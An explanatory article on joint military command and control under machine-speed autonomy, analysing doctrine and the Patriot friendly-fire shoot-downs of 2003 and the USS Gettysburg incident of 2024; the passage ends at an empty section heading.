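# Joint command and control when autonomous systems act faster than commanders can coordinate

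## How joint command works and why machine speed strains it

Joint command puts forces from two or more armed services, such as an army, a navy and an air force, under one commander for an operation. When other countries' forces also take part, the combined force is called a coalition or multinational force. In both cases, someone has to coordinate units that have trained separately and have different equipment and habits. Staff officers do most of this work. They gather reports, compare them with the plan, propose changes and write orders, which takes minutes at best and often hours.

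Autonomous platforms act on much shorter timescales. An autonomous platform is a vehicle or weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and carries out some actions without further human input. Examples range from a drone that reroutes around a storm to, more seriously, a missile battery that chooses which incoming rocket to shoot first. Older automated weapons, which follow fixed rules at high speed, raise much of the same difficulty, and the line between automated and autonomous is blurry. The main issue for joint command is whether a force containing such machines still acts on one plan and under one authority.

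### Who commands, who controls, who supplies

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines command and control (C2) as the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces to accomplish a mission. The US Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), distinguishes command from control. Command is legal authority that an individual, never a headquarters, holds by rank or appointment. A commander may delegate authority but stays accountable for what subordinates do with it. Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out the mission as the commander intends. It consists of direction, feedback, information and communication, runs in both directions between commander and forces, and takes time.

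A commander can lose control of a unit while still having command of it. If a drone unit acts on guidance that headquarters has already changed, the commander remains fully responsible for the unit but is not regulating its actions at that moment.

The United States separates building military forces from using them in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces this arrangement to the National Security Act of 1947. President Truman and others thought that the services had fought the Second World War without enough integration. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments organise, train and equip forces, and eleven combatant commands employ them. Seven of these commands cover regions of the world or space, and four cover functions such as transport and cyber operations. Orders run from the President to the Secretary of Defense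 to the combatant commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who include the heads of the services, advise but do not command combat forces. Congress set this chain of command in law in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on commanding operations lists the failed rescue of American hostages in Iran, the invasion of Grenada and the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut as background to that reform.

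The division lets each service become expert in its own kind of fighting. It also means that the Army and Navy choose different radios, software and operating rules for their drones, and the joint commander has to deal with the differences in the field. Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon official, described a much more centralised Chinese system at the *Virtual Panel Discussion on Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control* (2020), held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He said direct control runs from the Central Military Commission through theatre commands to tactical commanders.

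Two old principles guide joint commanders. Unity of command means that every force answers to one responsible commander for a given purpose. Unity of effort, a weaker principle, means that forces work towards the same end even if they share no commander. Coalitions often have to settle for unity of effort because governments attach caveats to the use of their troops and restrict what information they share. In *Command and Control in the Future*, a RAND Europe study for the UK Ministry of Defence, Lucas, Harrison and colleagues (2024) expect British forces to work often with partners that they can "neither command nor control" in the traditional sense. A government that forbids its soldiers to fire in some district will presumably forbid its drones to do so too, and the coalition's planning software will then have to include that restriction.

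### Synchronisation against initiative

The dictionary defines synchronisation as arranging military actions "in time, space, and purpose" to produce the most combat power at the place and time that matter. For example, artillery stops firing just before the infantry arrives, and jamming blinds a radar for the few minutes it takes bombers to pass. Some parts of an operation need tighter synchronisation than others. In an air assault, according to the Army manual, the flight and landing need precise synchronisation, while the ground manoeuvre that follows needs less detail.

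Charles Miller, in *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, takes an example from the analyst Jack Watling's work on Ukraine, where a successful attack goes in stages. Drones survey a sector, drones and artillery cut it off, more firepower wears down and pins the defenders, and only then do tanks and infantry close in. A subordinate who skipped to the last stage would lose his force to enemy fire.

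Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. Prussian reformers developed the idea after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, reasoning that an officer at the front often understood the battle better than the general staff did. The US Army's 1905 field regulations advised against detailed instructions where orders would take long to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime. Instead of detailed instructions, subordinates get the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and desired end that should be brief enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

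This freedom depends on shared understanding and reliable commitments, as an exchange of letters from the American Civil War shows. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far into enemy country as he could, in his own way. Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it within a week and promised to keep Johnston too busy to detach troops against the other Union armies. Grant left the method to Sherman, but the plan let him check whether Sherman had understood him, and the promise gave the other armies a commitment about timing that they could rely on.

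The Army manual states the same limit more generally. Before departing from orders, a subordinate weighs whether the benefit exceeds "the risk of desynchronizing the overall operation" and whether acting serves the higher commander's intent. He tells his commander first if there is time, but if waiting would mean losing an opportunity, he acts within that intent and reports afterwards.

Miller doubts that the balance American doctrine strikes between units' freedom and their coordination still suits modern operations. He borrows a trade-off from the economists Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos, in which units given more freedom adapt better but coordinate worse, and in the extreme case work at cross-purposes. A ground commander now depends on satellites, aircraft, cyber operations and drones that belong to others, which makes poor coordination more damaging. Cameras and satellites also give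 senior officers a view of the battle that their predecessors in the 1940s lacked. Miller would keep mission command as one style among several. Australian doctrine has moved roughly to this position and treats command as a spectrum, with "prescriptive command" at the most tightly controlled end, whereas the US Army still presents mission command as its approach to C2.

Miller also cites social scientists who argue that organisations needing quick decisions should centralise. Militaries usually claim instead that delegation makes an army quick. Both can be true, because one person decides faster than a committee, while a distant person waiting for reports decides more slowly than someone on the spot.

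### The shared picture and the loop

Either style of command fails if people have different pictures of the situation. In air defence, the remedy is a shared air picture, a common display of aircraft and missiles that computers and operators build from several units' sensors. At the CNAS panel, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, gave Britain in 1940 as his favourite example. Radar stations and observers sent their sightings to a filter centre at Bentley Priory, which merged them into one picture. The commander used it to tell the fighter sectors which attack was the main one, then left them to fight it. Work saw this as mission command inside a network, since the force needed the picture and the commander's intent but could do much of the rest itself.

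Radio data links now do this work automatically. Link 16, an encrypted link used by American and allied ships, aircraft and ground batteries, passes tracks between them in near real time. A track is a computer's record of one moving object. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, extends the idea far beyond air defence. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helps label tracks by sending a coded query, and an aircraft whose transponder answers correctly appears as a friend. A missing answer proves little, because the transponder may be off, broken or loaded with the wrong code. The Pentagon's dictionary describes the common tactical picture as "accurate and complete", but this is better read as an aim, because two radars can report one aircraft as two and data links spread wrong labels as fast as correct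 ones.

Discussions of autonomy focus on where a person stands in relation to "the loop". Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, take their terms from the analyst Paul Scharre. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

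The loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who divided any contest into four repeated steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed. The US Marine Corps uses Boyd's cycle as its basic description of C2. The side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage because the situation has already changed by the time the other side responds.

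Boyd's cycle also shows why a supervisor "on the loop" may be unable to control a weapon. She needs time to observe and orient before she can intervene. If she needs thirty seconds to understand what the weapon is doing and it fires after ten, she cannot make an informed decision to stop it in time.

### Sixty decisions between two orders

Temporal desynchronisation occurs when machines act or replan faster than commanders can observe, agree and issue new orders. In a hypothetical case, a joint staff updates its orders every 10 minutes, which is fast for a staff, while a machine under its direction replans every 10 seconds. The machine makes 60 decisions between one update and the next. The last of them is based on guidance almost 10 minutes old, or older counting the time the staff spent writing it.

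The gap in speed does no harm while the machine stays within limits the staff has approved. Suppose an unarmed reconnaissance drone has sole use, until noon, of a block of airspace five kilometres square and below 1,000 metres. However often it replans, every route open to it is within those limits. Commander's intent similarly sets the bounds within which a human subordinate may use initiative, but a person may notice when the bounds have stopped making sense. If a rescue helicopter has to cross the drone's block at 11.40, someone must reach the drone or its operator before then.

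Suppose a second service flies a machine in the same airspace, also replanning every 10 seconds, and at each step the two new plans have a 1 per cent chance of conflicting. Their routes might cross, or both machines might pick the same target and leave another uncovered. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one conflict in the 60 steps before the next update is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. The 1 per cent is made up and real conflicts would tend to cluster, so this calculation shows how small risks can accumulate between updates but does not predict how often any actual force would have conflicts.

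If a staff updated its orders every minute, conflicts would end sooner, but the chance of at least one in ten minutes would still be 45 per cent because the machines would still make 60 decisions. Separating the machines by height, area or type of target reduces the 1 per cent chance that each decision causes a conflict, and so does letting them exchange their plans directly. The services have to agree on such limits beforehand, and governments' rules on autonomous weapons may add others.

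Coordination can also fail for reasons that have little to do with speed. In functional desynchronisation, people and machines, or two services' machines, work from different data, rules or assumptions about who does what. For example, army air defence software might treat any aircraft without an IFF reply as suspect inside a certain zone, while air force planning software sends drones through that zone with their transponders off to hide them from the enemy. Each program is correct by its own service's rules. The combination would be dangerous at any speed, but slower equipment might give an officer time to telephone the other service.

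In the Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed*, Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, describes the human side of the same failure. Teams can look at identical data and reach incompatible conclusions because they have different authorities, incentives and assumptions. He imagines that an adversary declares a three-day exclusion zone at sea near an important island chain, and the President wants options. If planners ask an AI system for the best course of action (the military term for a candidate plan) before they have agreed on the political aim and the acceptable risk of escalation, the resulting plan may rest on one service's assumptions even though all the services must carry it out. Because the scenario is fictional, it can show how such a failure might happen but not how often it does.

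C2 integrity is a working definition, not an official term, for testing whether a force of this kind is still under command. A force has it when it acts only on valid orders, in line with the commander's current intent, and when the commander can redirect or stop it in time. Acting on a forged order breaks the first condition, and following an order the commander has since dropped breaks the second. The third depends on the radio link and the time available, which may be a quarter of an hour for a patrol drone and a few seconds for an interceptor missile. A machine can stay within every limit its operators set and still fail the test if the commander has changed her mind and cannot reach it.

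### Why armed forces want the speed anyway

Armed forces accept these risks because they fear a faster opponent more. The Army manual says that success depends on making and carrying out effective decisions faster than the enemy. Dougherty's classic case is France in 1940, where the Germans had commanders whose freedom let them move faster than a more rigid French hierarchy could respond.

Work applied the same reasoning to machines. He described a new era of "algorithmic warfare", which Chinese writers call "intelligentized" operations, with artificial intelligence at the centre of weapons, command decisions and logistics. In his summary of the Chinese view, the side with the better algorithms wins. The argument is strongest for tasks where people are already too slow to compete. Work's main example was cyber defence, where software has to detect and fight off a machine-generated attack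 without waiting for anyone. He made a similar point about electronic warfare, in which a jammed radio must find a usable frequency at once.

Faster decisions help less when the forces they direct move slowly. Simonetti and Tripodi quote a 2007 prediction by the Marine general James Cartwright that future decision cycles would last microseconds. That may hold for an exchange between computers, but a brigade still moves at the speed of its trucks, so deciding where to send it in a microsecond rather than a minute gains very little.

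Farnell argues that speed magnifies the effect of whatever a force puts in, so a staff that has not agreed on the problem will, with AI, carry out mismatched decisions sooner. He does not oppose the tools, but he wants leaders to settle definitions, assumptions and the limits of delegated action before they speed anything up.

Simonetti and Tripodi worry that generals and politicians will use fast networks to direct small units, because a distant headquarters that can watch a platoon may want to control it. Commanders would then dictate their subordinates' moves rather than prepare them to act on their own. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while decisions move up to fewer, more senior people, who may come to trust a machine's advice over their own staff's. They contrast the German 7th Panzer Division of 1940, which largely decided for itself,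 with the US 1st Marine Division in Iraq in 2003, whose whole chain of command followed its advance from afar. In Afghanistan, they add, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for squad and platoon operations.

The Afghan example is better evidence than the Iraqi one. In Iraq, by their own account, the higher headquarters could have controlled the division in detail and chose how much freedom to leave it. So the technology made over-centralisation possible but did not cause it. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that AI could help the commander at the front by condensing large amounts of information while leaving the decisions with him. Miller would regard some of the tighter control as overdue.

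If Simonetti and Tripodi are right about the direction, though, the sixty-decision gap widens, because more machine activity has to wait for fewer people. That direction also helps an enemy who attacks communications. Work told the CNAS panel that China's theory of victory is to break up the networks that connect American forces. Dougherty concluded that the United States should therefore rely more on mission command, but conceded that in twenty years of combat it had often advocated mission command without practising it. A force used to consulting its headquarters has the most to lose when communications fail, and its machines will still be replanning every ten seconds.

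## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Between the two shoot-downs, a US Air Force F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar. Although the Patriot is an automated weapon that does not make its own plans, its crews had to act before the services around them could determine whose aircraft were whose.

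### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the crew sits, and several launchers. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it as, for instance, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The classification depends on how the object flies and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to engage.

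In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer carried out most of the remaining steps. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and more risk of misidentifying it. Hawley's main complaint is that the Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence what the computer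 does.

When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed when crews had to defend against ballistic missiles, because intercepting one involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and according to Hawley, the Army came out of that war trusting it too much.

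In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no general air defence role but could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

At 02.48 local time on 23 March, the second of a pair of Tornados was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend, at a little under 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The fullest account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

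The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and an IFF query got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They believed they were the target and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

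Either of two IFF modes, Mode 4 or Mode 1, could have corrected the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but the Tornado's was not. The board suspected a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's equipment before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Loading them might not have saved the aircraft, since a power failure could presumably have disabled both modes.

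The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working largely alone, not that its machines were autonomous. The neighbouring battery had voice and data links to headquarters, which gave it access to a wider air picture. The board did not establish that anyone there had identified this particular Tornado, but it thought that with a better view of the airspace the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

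The inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, although an early press report, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had suggested that it missed a zone cleared for returning aircraft. The people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach. Responsibility for the airspace and the batteries was split. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries.

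US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the region, investigated separately. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but it listed seven other contributory factors. The minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The British explanation is more complete, because a silent transponder does not by itself make an aircraft look like a missile, and the Tornado also had to match criteria that were too broad.

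The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* attributes the inquiry's late publication partly to the difficulty of getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read.

### An F-16 near Najaf

The next day, a ground radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, according to a CENTCOM spokesman cited in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. The Army knew where its own radar was, but the pilot evidently did not get that information in a form he could use.

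Other pilots had faced similar trouble. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history by Lambeth, in which aircrews with a Patriot radar locked on to them manoeuvred hard and released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. They also made frantic calls to AWACS aircraft, the Air Force's flying radar stations, which had to relay their requests for the Army battery to break its lock.

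What happened at the battery is less clear. An unnamed official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said that nobody was hurt because the radar stood some way from the rest of the battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, reported that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the screen to notice that the radar was tracking an American jet.

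### An F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

UPI (2003) reported that Navy pilot Lieutenant Nathan White wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns. On 2 April he was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18 after a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported his aircraft to the air defence command centre as an incoming Iraqi missile, and the centre labelled it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected an apparent missile, and its crew concluded that they and the troops they were protecting were the target. According to the summary of CENTCOM's investigation, quoted in The Washington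 Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

Accounts of the next step differ. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", in breach of procedures. That wording fits Hawley's explanation that the tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know or did not remember that this would happen.

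Hawley also thinks that radar interference created a false track where there was no missile-like object, and that the interceptor's own seeker then searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing: How Systems Acquisition and Software Development Flaws Contribute to Military Accidents* (2024) explains that Patriot radars placed close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report should have added little confidence, because the same interference could have misled both crews.

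Navy officials told White's father that White saw the launches and radioed a warning, and that the missiles hit him less than ten seconds later. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and thought it reflected hindsight bias. CENTCOM's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

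Other parts of the force knew that two Navy jets were returning past Karbala. Nothing in the summary, as the two news organisations reported it, suggests that this information reached the Patriot crews. Unlike the isolated crew in Kuwait, the units involved were in contact with each other, and this spread the error.

### Millions of chances to be wrong

The Defense Science Board's task force examined all three incidents and found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. The shared air picture was also much poorer than people assumed. Patriot batteries, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links and software to match up their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile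 attack but not the very different conditions in Iraq in 2003.

In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The task force estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, often enough that even a very rare failure could kill someone.

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. American units carried out 11 engagements, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the second figure, because it indicates how far to trust an alarm once it appears. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a system that rarely mislabels an aircraft can still be wrong in many of its alarms.

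### Crews trained to trust the system

The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but included little on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

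The shoot-downs did not surprise Hawley, who had warned of the risks of automated air defence in a 1992 paper that was unpublished at the time. He attributes them mainly to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. An operator who only monitors a task also loses track of the situation and, over months, loses the skill to do the task by hand. Each uneventful shift makes checking seem less necessary. These effects leave the crew less prepared to correct the computer when it makes a mistake.

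In an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley partly blamed designers, who had automated every function they could and left the crew to supervise whatever remained. The Army's board criticised training that favoured rote drills over critical thinking. After 1991 the Army had cut training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

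*Machine Failing* disputes how much better crews could have done. It argues that the decisive mistakes came years earlier, when the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed the software in a fixed sequence that involved soldiers only at the end, too late to change the basic design. It cites Paul Scharre, who found that operational testing had already revealed the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in training. Once the system had mislabelled a track, even an experienced operator had little time or information with which to overrule it.

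Hawley agrees with much of this and criticises the same method of development. The remaining disagreement is over whether more expertise would have been enough to prevent the shoot-downs, and the answer differs between the two. In Kuwait, the crew had a false symbol, a silent transponder and a weak radio link, so expertise alone might not have been enough. At Karbala, the tactical director might have prevented the shoot-down by remembering which mode the batteries were in. The evidence cannot settle the matter because no better-trained Patriot crews fought in the same conditions. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but poor at predicting when or how often.

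### What speed explains

Speed played some part in the loss of the Tornado. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the crew acted quickly partly because the doctrine was to engage early. One minute would have been long enough to identify the aircraft with a working transponder, or probably with a proper link to headquarters. The loss was mostly due to functional desynchronisation, because the route planners, the people who set the classification criteria and the battery crew were working from different assumptions about what would be flying in the area.

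The Patriot's speed played a smaller part in the F-16 incident, because the battery launched nothing. The pilot may have felt that he had only seconds, but his problem was that he mistook an American radar for an enemy one.

Speed mattered more at Karbala. Commanders had deliberately put a human decision between the computer and the launch. If Hawley's account is right, the director meant "ready" only as preparation, but it allowed the computer to fire, and the launcher fired before anyone could notice the difference. A slower system would have left time for a second order. In C2 integrity terms, the battery fired without a valid order to fire. The crew had under ten seconds to abort, too little time for anyone with more authority to step in.

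### Whether slower approval would have let missiles through

Defenders of automatic fire can cite Patriot's record against ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported nine intercepts in nine engagements. A Defense Science Board task force counted eight successes and one probable success. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), objected that the Army's report documented 23 Iraqi launches. The figures are compatible because the task force counted only missiles that threatened areas assigned to Patriot. It found that none of those missiles did any damage.

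A missile that gets through can kill far more people than a mistaken shot. In 1991 a timing error in the Patriot's software let a Scud through to a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers. If a missile that gets through would kill 28 people, a mistaken shot would kill an aircrew of two, and the interceptor always hits, then firing kills fewer people on average than holding fire whenever the chance that the target is a real missile exceeds 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent. In 2003 nine out of 11 targets were real missiles. This calculation supports firing readily, but it treats one of the worst missile strikes as typical and leaves out the option of waiting a few seconds for better information.

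That option was available in Kuwait. The crew there thought they faced an anti-radiation missile, so a stricter rule for that class of target would have put the battery itself at more risk but would not have slowed its defence against ballistic missiles. The objection is stronger for Karbala, where the supposed target was a ballistic missile.

The delay added by human approval also depends on who has to give it. A crew member pressing a button at the console adds much less delay than a call to another service's headquarters. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley thinks that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this and that the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

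In a large attack, even pressing a button to consent to fire may be too slow. Hawley accepts that many missiles at once could overwhelm operators, and that a crew which trusts the computer too little can then fail as badly as one which trusts it too much. Roughly 44 soldiers with two Patriot batteries faced a large attack in June 2025, when they defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles, according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*. A force like that would probably do best to require consent in ordinary conditions and switch to automatic fire when a heavy attack begins. Someone would still have to recognise that conditions had changed and make sure everyone knew which mode was on.

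### What the Army and the RAF changed

The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so readying a launcher should no longer amount to permission to fire. The Army also gave battalions satellite radios to connect them with the headquarters that identify targets and authorise shots. It improved the software that classifies objects and matches tracks. The Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

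The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

Training changed less. Instructors now included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team also ran a successful demonstration of longer, harder practice under expert instructors. Units could then buy the extra equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its training around the method, and operators still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in the Patriot's operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Friendly shoot-downs have also continued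 in other forces, including by USS Gettysburg in 2024 and over the Gulf in 2026.

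## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the Gulf shoot-downs of 2026

The Patriot crews of 2003 had poor links to the rest of the force. The American cruiser USS Gettysburg had much better links in December 2024, when its crew shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship, the jets and the admiral commanding them belonged to the same service and carrier group, and people made both decisions to fire.

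Friendly forces shot down four more American jets in 2026: three F-15Es over Kuwait in March and an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Far less is known about these losses, and no public evidence shows that autonomy caused them.

### The ship in charge of air defence

The aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to take over the defence of shipping against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. One of its escorts, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, arrived on 18 December. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was the group's air defence commander and directed its missile defence. Another officer, aboard the Truman, controlled the fighters that patrolled against missiles and drones. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), in which an Indian Air Force officer uses the Navy's report to reconstruct the friendly-fire incident that followed,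 calls this division "a small but crucial disconnect".

Both officers answered to the admiral commanding the group, who used command by negation. Under this method, a subordinate acts within the commander's intent without asking first, and the commander steps in only to forbid something. This saves time when missiles are coming in, but subordinates also treat the commander's silence as approval.

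The ship could recognise friendly aircraft electronically in three ways. Mode 5 is the current encrypted form of IFF. Each aircraft also automatically reports its identity and position over Link 16. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one track. According to Shukla, the Gettysburg had known problems with all three when it deployed.

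The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shoot-down to too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not press their doubts with those making the decisions.

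### From the first strike to the last landings

The times below are in Zulu (Greenwich) time, three hours behind local time. The shooting took place on 21 December Zulu time, which was 22 December local time.

That evening the group carried out its first strike on Houthi positions. In Shukla's chronology, fighters assigned to air defence took off at 16.49, followed at 17.11 by an E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that monitors the airspace for the whole group. At 18.15 the Gettysburg lost Link 16. The strike jets left two minutes later, and at 18.21 the E-2D reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away.

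At 20.03 the strike jets reported they had dropped their weapons, while the E-2D was tracking eight more threats. The Houthis had responded sooner than the group expected, so commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to air defence. According to Air Force Times, Hodges told investigators that this "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Link 16 came back just after 21.00, so the plan apparently changed while the air defence ship was without its main data link.

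TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official as saying that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. By 21.51 all the strike jets had landed, but two defensive patrols, some jets fitted out as refuelling tankers and the E-2D were still in the air. Observers on the Gettysburg wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft was back.

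### Two missiles in 40 seconds

At 23.23 the Gettysburg's crew detected two incoming tracks, which were in fact F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. The first, a tanker, had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. The second was five nautical miles behind, or about a minute at that speed.

The cruiser's anti-aircraft warfare officer, tactical action officer and captain handled the decision. At 23.24 the crew announced by radio that they were engaging a track with "birds", meaning missiles, and fired an SM-2 in what they considered self-defence. They followed a similar process for the second track and fired again about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts the shots at 23.25 to 23.26, about a minute later than Shukla does.

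The first jet's pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them. They had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for landing, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion, then another launch, and called mayday. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the second jet's pilot lighting the afterburners and deciding to wait one more second before ejecting. The motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

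The cruiser's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. A helicopter was approaching the cruiser's deck, and nobody had warned its crew about the missile launches. The first launch dazzled their night-vision goggles, and the cruiser fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

The crew fired about a minute after detecting the two tracks. The second aircrew saw the first explosion before the second launch, so the first missile must have reached its target in about 40 seconds or less. The mistaken belief that all friendly aircraft had landed may have lasted more than an hour without harming anyone, but the crew destroyed a jet roughly two minutes after the tracks appeared.

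### Stopping an engagement already under way

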